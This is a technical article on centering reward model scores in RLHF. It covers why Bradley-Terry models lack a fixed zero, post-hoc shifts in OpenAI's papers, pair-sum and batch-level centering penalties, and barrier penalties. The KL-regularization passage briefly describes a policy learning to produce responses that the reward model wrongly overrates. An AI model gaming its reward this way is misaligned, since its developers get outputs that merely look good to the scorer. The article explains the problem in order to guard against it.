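# Centering reward model scores: zero-mean penalties and bias normalization

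## Why does a reward model have no natural zero?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. It has no natural zero because developers train it on comparisons between responses, which determine how far apart two scores should be but not what either score should be. Developers who want a fixed zero have to center the model themselves, which usually means making some average score equal zero.

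Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic steps. Developers train a language model to respond to users' questions, collect people's preferences between answers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. They then train the language model further so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, which replaces human judges because this step produces too many answers for people to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. People chose which of two short video clips they preferred instead of scoring each one, because they found comparisons easier in some domains. Reward models lack a natural zero because they are trained on comparisons like these rather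 than on scores.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a judge, either a person or another AI model, preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. Of the labelers' judgments, only the order of the responses was used to train the reward model.

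To get from such labels to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first applied to problems like ranking sports teams from match results. It assigns each competitor i a positive strength p_i and puts the chance that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Reward modeling treats the two responses as the competitors and writes each strength as the exponential of a score. With r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

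P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this setup to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

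L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training lowers the average of L over all pairs. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The difference is 1, the model's preference probability is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Had the model scored the two the wrong way round, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313, so training would push the scores apart in the right direction.

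Now suppose the scores are 102 and 101. The difference is still 1, the probability still 0.731 and the loss still 0.313. Adding 100 to both scores multiplies both strengths by e^100, which cancels in the ratio. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same shift leaves the loss on every further pair unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and does not even imply that the response is better than average.

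A reward model would have no natural zero even if its judges were careful and consistent. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices exactly. Each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the larger total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Even under these assumptions, their theory guarantees recovery of the true values only up to an additive constant. For example, a generous annotator who adds three points to every response and a harsh one who subtracts three will, other things equal, produce identical labels.

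### Global offsets and prompt offsets

The constant of 100 in the example is a global offset, one number added to every score a reward model gives. The loss leaves room for much more than that. Take any function C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For any preference pair,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

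The prompt offset C(x) can take a different value for every prompt, but it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt because both scores include it.

One reward model might score two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a programming question 4 and 1. A second model might score the cooking answers 7 and 6, and the programming answers −1 and −4. Both models imply preference probabilities of 0.731 for the cooking pair and 0.953 for the programming pair, so they have the same loss. But the first model gives its highest score to a programming answer, while the second scores both cooking answers above both programming answers.

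In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined because, for any reward model, many others fit the preferences equally well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and note that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. This also holds for rankings of several responses, at least under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

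Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench do not detect prompt offsets either. They check whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order people prefer, and an offset does not change that ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to pick the best examples from a large mixed dataset.

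Different training data would remove some of this freedom. Sun and colleagues consider comparisons between responses to different prompts. The score difference in such a pair contains C(x₁) − C(x₂), which does not cancel, so the labels constrain the prompt offsets relative to one another. If the comparisons link all the prompts, only the global offset stays free. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that reward models trained on annotations of individual examples, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, are not underdetermined, because each label gives the model a value to match. The same neural network can therefore have a well-defined zero or lack one, depending on the labels used to train it.

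### Where a trained model's offset comes from

A trained reward model still returns definite numbers, and their average has to come from somewhere. Developers usually build the model from an existing language model by replacing its output layer with a small linear layer, the reward head. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its internal representation of the text, and the head computes

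r = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b, the bias term, is a single number added to every score. The bias term is thus itself a global offset, and one might expect training to find a good value for it.

Training on preference pairs leaves the bias term b at its initial value. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that a pair calls for. If d is the score difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), the gradient equals (σ(d) − 1) times the gradient of d. Both scores include b, so it cancels in d, and the derivative of d with respect to b is zero. Their formula for the total size of the gradient therefore has one part for the language model and one for w, but none for b. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters toward zero during training, can still move b, but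 it does so regardless of the preferences. Some implementations leave b out.

The rest of the offset comes from w·h. If μ is the average of h over some set of responses, the average score on that set is w·μ + b. Developers typically initialize w with small random numbers, so the average starts at a random value. Each training step then adds to w a multiple of h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the representations of the preferred and the rejected response. This changes the score of every other response whose representation has a nonzero dot product with that difference, including responses to unrelated prompts. The loss does not make these changes average out to zero.

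Prompt offsets arise the same way. Suppose judges tend to prefer the more detailed of two answers. Training then raises the weight on features of h that go with detail, and if all the answers to a prompt are detailed, their scores all rise together. This shared rise doesn't change the ranking or the loss within that prompt, so nothing there pushes later steps to undo it. Training also adjusts the language model underneath the head, with similar side effects.

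The drift can be large. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a reproduction of early OpenAI work on summarizing Reddit posts, with reward models in three sizes and four random seeds per size. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the seeds.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean score | Spread of scores within a model | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 0.628 ± 0.002 |
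| 2.8 billion | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 0.669 ± 0.003 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.783 ± 1.545 | 1.912 ± 0.078 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, changing the seed shifted the mean score by more than the typical spread in the scores a single model gave to different responses, while accuracy barely changed. Four seeds are too few to estimate the size of this shift precisely, but the contrast with accuracy is clear. The scores of preferred responses also fluctuated during training, while loss and accuracy looked stable.

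Learned prompt offsets carry some information about response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, where people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent of responses with the highest reward model scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve separately generated responses. The subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, yet it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected set for all six of the main reward models they tested. Three of the six were trained on ratings, which constrain prompt averages. The other three are the informative ones here because they were trained on pairwise preferences, which do not, and their selections lost between 0.148 and 0.333 points. Before the subtraction, the six models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared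 with 2.83 for random selection.

So the prompt offsets of these models carried some information about which prompts had better answers. The feature sharing described above probably explains this, since a feature that marks the better answer within many prompts will often also mark prompts whose answers are generally good. But this is a side effect of training, and the loss would be just as low without it.

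### What people do with the scores

Score differences have a testable meaning, unlike offsets. A difference of d means that the log odds of a judge preferring the higher-scoring response are d, which gives even odds at 0 and a probability of 0.731 at 1. Doubling every score would raise that 0.731 to 0.881 and change the loss, so the preference data constrain the scale. A developer can also check the predicted probabilities against fresh labels. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that larger differences went with higher accuracy, though the predicted probabilities did not match the observed frequencies well. The offset cannot be checked this way, because labels comparing two responses to the same prompt give no information about it.

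Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Because all n responses share a prompt, a global offset or a prompt offset shifts all their scores equally and can't change which one is picked.

Policy training uses the scores to change the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The usual aim is the KL-regularized objective: find the policy π that maximizes

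E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the expected score when prompts x come from a training set and the policy generates the responses y. The reference policy π_ref is the language model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference policy, and the coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, and a policy trained only to maximize the score will learn to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

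An ensemble is another defense against such errors. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores with an aggregation rule, such as the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They hope the models err on different responses, so that when one model overrates a bad response, the others do not. The rule combines scores from separately trained models, each with its own offsets.

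Researchers recognized early that reward models have no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them, partly because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined" by the learning problem. They also normalized each member of their ensemble before averaging. Later work on language models has mainly used two remedies. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a post-hoc shift, which subtracts a constant from a finished model's scores so that a chosen set of responses averages zero. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their ensembles with a centering penalty, an extra loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

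## How does shifting the scores after training work?

A post-hoc shift changes one number in a finished reward model. The developer first chooses a reference set, a collection of prompts with a response to each, and runs the model over it. If the set has n responses, their average score is

m = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The developer then replaces the bias term b in the reward head with b − m. Since the head computes w·h + b, this lowers every score by m, and the reference set's mean score becomes zero. If the head has no bias term, the developer can get the same result by storing m with the model and subtracting it from each output.

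Shifting the scores takes one pass over the reference set and no further training. The set does not need to be large, because the standard error of the mean score m is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of responses. If s is 1.9, about the spread within the largest reward models in the Reddit summarization study, the standard error is about 0.19 with 100 responses and about 0.02 with 10,000.

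The result depends on which responses are in the reference set. If μ is the average representation h over the reference set and μ′ is the average over another set, the other set's shifted scores average w·(μ′ − μ). This is zero only if the reward model gives both sets the same average score. If a developer centers a reward model on human-written answers, a language model's answers to the same prompts can still average well above or below zero.

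### The reference sets in OpenAI's papers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, normalized the reward model's scores to have variance 1 as well as mean 0 on a reference set. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. Their labelers picked the best of four responses instead of the better of two, but a constant added to all four scores still cancels in the loss. The reference set contained responses sampled from the language model before reinforcement learning, using prompts from the task's dataset.

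They normalized the scores to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training. In the runs that collected labels continuously, they trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times during it, each time from a new random head. A single policy therefore learned from 20 reward models in turn, each with its own arbitrary offset. Without normalization, the policy's average score could have jumped at every swap even if its responses had not changed. The language model that supplied the reference samples stayed fixed, so normalization gave all 20 reward models the same zero point.

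The paper covers the procedure in one sentence. Huang, Liu and von Werra (2023) give the details in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a blog post about reproducing OpenAI's code that preceded the similarly titled 2024 paper. The code passes each score through two extra parameters:

normalized score = gain × score + bias.

The method first sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0 so that it measures the raw scores. It then samples responses, scores them, computes the scores' mean m and standard deviation s, and sets the gain to 1/s and the bias to −m/s. For example, if the raw scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5, which is one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1.

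OpenAI's code did this both before and after training the reward model. Before training, the bias has no effect because it cancels in the loss, but the gain sets the initial size of the score differences. After training, both affect the scores the policy receives.

The gain, unlike the bias, rescales the score differences, so they no longer equal the log odds that the model learned from the labels.

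The next paper in the series, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), normalized only the mean. It shifted the finished reward model's scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset averaged zero. Reddit users had written these summaries of their own posts, under the heading "TL;DR", whereas the previous paper had normalized against a language model's samples. The filtered dataset held 123,169 posts, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

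Stiennon and colleagues don't explain either change. Leaving the variance alone does keep score differences interpretable as log-odds, which is how they describe the model's output. They also collected labels in large batches and retrained between batches, so they had less need to keep the scale steady while a policy was training.

Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues set a bias in InstructGPT's reward model so that the mean score of the labeler demonstrations was zero. These demonstrations are answers that hired contractors wrote to show the behavior OpenAI wanted. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts, some from users of OpenAI's API and some that the labelers wrote themselves. OpenAI had already used the demonstrations to train the supervised model from which both the reward model and the policy started.

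They justified the step by noting that shifting the scores doesn't change the reward model's loss. This explains why the step is harmless to the reward model, but not why it would help the policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) offers a motive. It notes that subtracting a constant keeps the order of responses but can change the variance of the gradients (the noise in the policy's updates) and so make training unstable. How much of this noise remains depends on the algorithm that trains the policy.

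The same paper describes a variant that computes the mean and standard deviation from each batch of responses during policy training. The reference set is then the policy's current responses, so the raw score that corresponds to zero changes as the policy improves. A developer who logged only the normalized scores would see an average of zero in every batch, and would need the raw scores to tell whether the policy was improving.

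### Evidence from the reproductions

Neither reproduction isolates the effect of the shift. Huang, Liu and von Werra matched the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code very closely, which suggests that they understood its normalization correctly. But both programs normalize, so the match doesn't show what happens without normalization.

The 2024 paper *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* followed the recipe of Stiennon and colleagues. It ran each reward model over the supervised dataset, whose training split has 116,722 posts with reference summaries, and stored the mean score as a bias in the reward head. The paper did not test how policies performed without this step.

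They did test reward whitening, which sounds similar but leaves the offset in place. In each small batch during PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used), their whitening function subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the mean back, so only the spread changes. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred those summaries less often. Among summaries of similar relative length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. These results are evidence about the scale of the scores and don't show whether centering helps.

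### Open toolkits in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for the TRL training library, recommended mean-zero scores for many uses. It described subtracting the model's average score as a common method but did not specify which responses to average over. The trainer's only centering setting was a centering penalty, which was off by default. In EasyDeL, another open-source toolkit, the *reward config* (2026) has the same kind of penalty on by default.

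Others make normalization optional or don't mention it. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, written for a 2026 version of the toolkit, lists a switch for normalizing the reward model during PPO. Ai2's *reward modeling* page documents the code behind the reward model for Tülu 3, an open family of language models. Its implementation details cover padding, dropout and the initial weights of the reward head. The page cites the 2020 summarization paper for the initial weights but doesn't list that paper's normalization step.

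Newer training algorithms may partly explain why shifting the scores is no longer standard. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes a toolkit that trains Bradley-Terry reward models, which developers can use with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score from each score, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result.

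### What one shift leaves unchanged

A post-hoc shift adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change the difference between any two scores from the same model, even when the responses answer different prompts. The model therefore ranks responses the same way and has the same accuracy on preference pairs. The shift matters only when someone compares a score with a number from elsewhere, such as another reward model's score or the fixed −1 that OpenAI's 2019 code gave to responses without a proper ending.

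The shift subtracts the same number from every score, so it preserves differences between prompts as well as within them. Suppose the demonstrations for three prompts score 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting their mean, 6, gives −2, 0 and 2. The scores now average zero but are as far apart as before.

The remaining spread may exist because the third demonstration is better than the first by the judges' standards, or because all three are equally good and the model adds prompt offsets of −2, 0 and 2. It could also be a mixture of the two. Preference pairs can't show which explanation is right, because prompt offsets cancel within each pair.

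The sign of a shifted score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a response scored higher than the demonstration for its own prompt. For example, a response to the first prompt with a raw score of 5 has a shifted score of −1, even though it scored one point higher than the demonstration. A response to the third prompt with a raw score of 7 has a shifted score of 1, even though it scored one point lower than the demonstration.

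Scores in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* show the same pattern. They come from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. One of the two posts is about a man with feelings for a friend, and the other is about a dispute over a loud television.

| Summary | Post about a friend | Post about a television |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the Reddit user | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| Written by the supervised model | −3.42 | −3.99 |
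| Written by the PPO policy | 2.87 | 1.33 |

The two human-written summaries score 3 points apart, and the preference data can't be used to determine how much of that gap is due to quality. The supervised model's summaries have similarly low scores, but the first is 1.76 points below the human-written summary of the same post, and the second is 5.33 points below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the human-written summary with probability 0.85 for the first post and 0.995 for the second. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change these within-post comparisons.

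Subtracting one constant from every score does not change their variance, though some descriptions of the method suggest it does. Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier work normalized rewards to have expected value zero "for all x", that is, for every prompt, to lower the variance of the reward. Centering each prompt separately would lower the variance by removing the differences between prompt averages. But the OpenAI papers describe a single average over a whole dataset.

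Developers could center each prompt separately by subtracting the score of a demonstration, or the average score of several sampled responses, from every score for that prompt. This removes prompt offsets completely, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the reference responses to different prompts. Those differences can matter, as they did in the HelpSteer experiment. The method also requires reference responses for every prompt the model will be used on.

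## How does a centering penalty work during training?

A centering penalty fixes the offsets while the reward model is still learning, and it needs no separate reference set. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss that grows with the pair sum, which is the preferred response's score plus the rejected response's score:

L = E[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] + η E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²].

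E is the average over training pairs, and η is a small positive coefficient. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is zero when the two scores sum to zero, as 0.5 and −0.5 do, and positive otherwise. The paper sets η to 0.01 for both tasks in which its reward models learned from pairs, Reddit summarization and dialogue with an assistant. It uses the penalty because it combines reward models into ensembles, and a median or minimum across several models means little if each one shifts the scores for a prompt by a different amount.

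The formula above differs in sign from the published one. Equation 2 of the paper adds the penalty to the log-likelihood of the preferences, which training maximizes. As written, this would reward large pair sums, and a model could improve its objective without limit by raising every score. The plus sign is almost certainly a mistake, because the surrounding text describes pulling the sums toward zero. Two later papers have the signs right. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) subtracts the penalty from a log-likelihood that training maximizes, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds it to a loss that training minimizes.

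### A single pair

For a single pair of responses, the penalty removes the offset without affecting the preference. To see this, replace the two scores with their difference and their sum:

d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and s = r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻).

The scores can be recovered as (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, so no information is lost. In these variables the loss for the pair is

−log σ(d) + ηs².

The preference loss depends only on d, and the penalty depends only on s. If the reward model can assign any score to each response, and no response appears in more than one pair, training can optimize d and s independently. The best s is then zero for any value of d, so the preferred response scores d/2 and the rejected one scores −d/2.

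If the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected response scores 4, the difference is 1, so the preference loss is 0.313. The sum is 9, so with η = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01 × 9² = 0.81, more than twice the preference loss. Lowering both scores by 4.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves the preference loss at 0.313 and reduces the penalty to zero.

Gradient descent brings the sum s toward zero by pushing both scores in the same direction. The derivative of the penalty ηs² with respect to either score is 2ηs, which is 0.18 in this example. With a step size of 1, the penalty lowers both scores by 0.18, while the preference loss raises the preferred score by 0.269 and lowers the rejected one by the same amount. The new scores are 5.089 and 3.551. A larger η would bring the sum to zero faster, but it would not change where the scores end up as long as they can change independently.

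The penalty also gives equivalent reward models the same scores. In the earlier cooking and programming example, one model scored the pairs (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the other scored them (7, 6) and (−1, −4). Their average penalties are 0.17 and 0.97. Minimizing the penalty while keeping the difference within each pair gives both models scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for cooking and 1.5 and −1.5 for programming. A post-hoc shift could not do this because it leaves prompt offsets in place.

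In a real reward model, the penalty can shift the scores most simply by changing the bias term b in the reward head. The Bradley-Terry loss gives b no gradient, as Xie and colleagues showed. But b enters the pair sum twice, so the penalty's derivative with respect to b is 4η times the average pair sum. Training can only settle when that average is zero, so the mean score across all preferred and rejected responses in the training data must also be zero. This holds for any positive η, provided that training runs long enough and weight decay doesn't interfere. If the head has no bias term, the network's other weights have to produce the shift.

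### What the penalty leaves free

Scores of 10 and −10 cost nothing under the penalty, because they sum to zero. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the scale of the scores. This separates it from an ordinary squared penalty on each score, which equals

r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)² = (s² + d²)/2

and so shrinks the difference along with the sum. The documentation of Swift, an open-source training library, calls the centering coefficient an L2 regularization coefficient that encourages outputs close to zero. That description fits the penalty on each score better than the one in Swift's own formula, which squares the pair sum.

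The centering penalty does not limit the difference d between the two scores in a pair. If every label favors the same response, the preference loss keeps falling as d grows, and the scores of a flexible enough model keep moving apart until training stops. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* keeps d finite by combining the penalty with label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the model can give each response any score, the loss is then lowest at a difference of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and the penalty puts the two scores at 1.47 and −1.47.

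These two tools correspond to a distinction in the statistics of paired comparisons. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) examines two ways to keep Bradley-Terry estimates from becoming extreme. One adds fractional wins and losses to every matchup, much as label smoothing does. This shrinks the differences between competitors but does not set the zero point, so the statistician still has to add a centering constraint. The other adds an imaginary opponent of fixed strength, against whom every competitor has a balanced record. This pulls each competitor's strength toward the fixed value, which both sets the zero point and shrinks the differences. The pair-sum penalty on separate pairs differs from both methods because it sets the zero point without changing the differences.

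### Several responses to one prompt

The penalty starts to affect the differences between scores when a response appears in more than one pair, as in rankings like InstructGPT's. Each response's score would then enter several pair sums, and in general no set of scores could make all the sums zero while keeping the differences.

Let the K responses to a prompt have scores r₁ to r_K. Expanding the square for every pair gives

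Σ over pairs (rᵢ + rⱼ)² = (K − 1) Σ rᵢ² + 2 Σ over pairs rᵢrⱼ.

The last term equals (Σ rᵢ)² − Σ rᵢ², so the total is

(K − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)².

The first term vanishes when K = 2, leaving only the square of the sum, but for larger K it adds an ordinary squared penalty on each score. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 are centered, but their pair sums are 1, 0 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. The formula gives the same result, (3 − 2) × 2 + 0² = 2. This penalty reaches zero only if all three scores are zero, which would erase the ranking.

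A second form of the identity separates the offset from the differences. If m is the mean of the K scores and v is their variance, meaning the average squared distance from m, the average squared pair sum is

4m² + [2(K − 2)/(K − 1)] v.

The penalty on the mean stays the same for any K, while the penalty on the variance grows from zero at K = 2 to 1.33v at K = 4 and 1.75v at K = 9.

At the usual coefficient, η = 0.01, the penalty has a modest effect. Suppose judges' choices among three responses follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 1, 0 and −1, and there are enough labels to learn the exact probabilities. The loss is then lowest at scores of about 0.95, 0 and −0.95, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second falls from 0.731 to 0.722. The penalty matters more when the labels are unanimous, because the preference loss alone would push the scores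 apart without limit. With the penalty, they settle near 2.86, 0 and −2.86.

Which pairs the developer forms also matters. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model for mathematics that learned from six responses to each problem, some positive and the rest negative. Its loss compares each positive response with each negative one and never compares two responses from the same group. The published loss has no centering penalty, but if a developer added one to those pairs, the average squared pair sum would be

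(a + c)² + v₊ + v₋,

where a and c are the mean scores of the positive and negative responses and v₊ and v₋ are the variances within each group. The gap between the groups would cost nothing. The penalty would shrink only the differences within each group, on which the labels give no information anyway.

With full rankings, a developer can avoid penalizing differences between scores by squaring the sum of all K scores instead of each pair sum. This keeps only the (Σ rᵢ)² part of the identity.

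### Shared weights

A reward model computes every score with the same weights, so training can't adjust each score independently. A weight change that brings one pair's sum closer to zero also changes other scores, and it can change the score differences within pairs even when no response appears in two pairs.

The reward head alone is enough to show this. With score w·h + b, the penalty on a pair changes the weights w by a multiple of −s(h⁺ + h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. For a step of size a, this changes the pair's own difference by

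−2ηas(‖h⁺‖² − ‖h⁻‖²),

where ‖h‖² is the squared length of a representation. If the sum is positive and the preferred response has the longer representation, the penalty narrows the gap between the two scores. If the rejected response has the longer one, the gap widens.

The effect can be large when a feature distinguishes answers within a prompt and also varies between prompts. For example, a reward model might score answers only by their level of detail, using the formula w × detail + b. One prompt has answers with detail levels of 3 and 2, and another has answers with levels of 1 and 0. For both prompts, judges prefer the more detailed answer with probability 0.731. Without a penalty, training would give w = 1.

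Adjusting b can make the average pair sum zero, but it can't make both sums zero. At the best value of b, the sums are 2w and −2w, so the average penalty is 4ηw². Training can reduce this penalty only by lowering w, the weight on detail. With η = 0.01, training settles at w = 0.72, and the score gap between the two answers to each prompt shrinks by 28 percent. The predicted preference probability falls from 0.731 to 0.673.

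Real reward models are much more flexible than this. Their input includes the prompt as well as the response, so they can learn that a prompt tends to get detailed answers and subtract a suitable amount from all of those answers' scores. How much this reduces the penalty depends on the network and the data. The example still shows why η matters in practice, even though it doesn't affect the best scores for a pair considered on its own.

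Because of the same flexibility, the penalty may not center scores on new prompts. Training pulls the pair sums toward zero only for prompts in the training set. The offset on a new prompt will be small only if the network has learned something general about what makes its scores for a prompt too high or too low.

### Penalizing the batch average instead

Developers who want to fix the global offset and leave the prompt offsets mostly alone can average the pair sums over a training batch and then square the result. Squaring each sum before averaging would also penalize the prompt offsets.

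Let s̄ be the mean pair sum over all training data and V the variance of the pair sums. The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues averages the squares, which gives

E[s²] = s̄² + V.

If a batch contains B pairs drawn independently at random, the square of the batch's mean pair sum has the expected value

s̄² + V/B.

The two penalties put the same weight on s̄, which a global offset changes, but different weights on V, which includes the variation in prompt offsets. With a batch of 64 pairs, the size Eisenstein and colleagues used for dialogue, the batch-level penalty puts 1/64 as much weight on V as the other penalty does. With one pair per batch, the two penalties are identical.

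Suppose the model that scored the cooking answers 7 and 6 and the programming answers −1 and −4 is trained on many such pairs, in equal numbers. The pair sums are 13 and −5, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 81. Before multiplication by η, the pair-level penalty is 16 + 81 = 97, and the batch-level penalty with 64 pairs is about 17.3. Subtracting 2 from every score reduces the pair-level penalty to 81 and the batch-level penalty to about 1.3. The batch-level penalty is then close to zero, although the model still scores both cooking answers far above both programming answers.

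The weight on prompt offsets also depends on the batch size, and doubling the batch halves the weight. If a batch includes several pairs from the same prompt, their sums tend to rise and fall together, so the weight falls by less than the formula suggests.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. This batch-level penalty squares the mean of all 2B scores in the batch. That mean is half the average pair sum, so the penalty is a quarter of the batch-level one above. Their largest coefficient, 0.01, therefore corresponds to 0.0025 on the squared mean pair sum. For policy training, they chose a reward model with a coefficient of 0.001.

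The scores moved toward zero in their experiments. The plotted average scores ran from about 1 to 3 for policies trained against a plain reward model, while those for policies trained against a regularized one ran from about −0.75 to 1. A single pair of reward models could differ this much by chance, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The penalty squares the mean score of a batch, so its derivative is the same for every score in that batch. If the mean is positive, the penalty pushes every score down, including one already at −10. Outliers at 10 and −10 cancel in the mean and add nothing to the penalty. This is hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' description of the penalty as mainly a restraint on extreme scores. They give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would shrink outliers but is not the derivative of a squared mean. Any restraint on extreme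 scores would have to come from the shared weights. In their reward models, the penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons and lowered it on easy ones.

### Keeping scores within a range

Developers who want to limit the scale as well can penalize each score separately. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model for an open language model, trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from fields such as dialogue, poetry and coding. Its preference loss is a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that puts more weight on difficult pairs. Since this variant depends only on the difference between two scores, it leaves the offset free too. The developers added a penalty on each score r of

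−[log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)],

with a coefficient of 0.02.

This expression is lowest at r = 0 and rises to infinity as r approaches 5 or −5. This keeps scores within that range, so the difference between two scores can't exceed 10. For a pair with a fixed difference, the penalty is lowest when the scores are symmetric around zero, as with the pair-sum penalty. Unlike that penalty, it also favors smaller differences.

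Within the range, however, the barrier penalty pulls scores only weakly toward the center. Moving a pair of scores from 4.5 and 3.5 to 0.5 and −0.5 lowers the barrier penalty, summed over both scores and multiplied by its coefficient, by 0.046. The same move lowers the pair-sum penalty by 0.64 at η = 0.01. The barrier therefore mainly limits the range of scores, and it penalizes many different offsets within that range almost equally.

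InternLM2's developers wanted scores to stay consistent across reward models so they wouldn't have to retune PPO's reward-related settings for each new one. OpenAI normalized the mean and variance of its reward models in 2019 for a similar reason. A barrier helps control both during training, but doesn't fix either at a particular value.

### The option in TRL

Hugging Face's TRL library implements the pair-sum penalty, so most developers who use it don't need to write it themselves. The library's `center_rewards_coefficient` setting corresponds to η. The trainer multiplies the squared pair sum by this coefficient and adds the result to the preference loss.

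Hugging Face's documentation for TRL version 0.11.2 listed the centering penalty as off by default and recommended a value of 0.01, the same value that Eisenstein and colleagues used. By August 2026, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gave 1.10.0 as the latest stable version of TRL, and the documented default and recommendation were unchanged.

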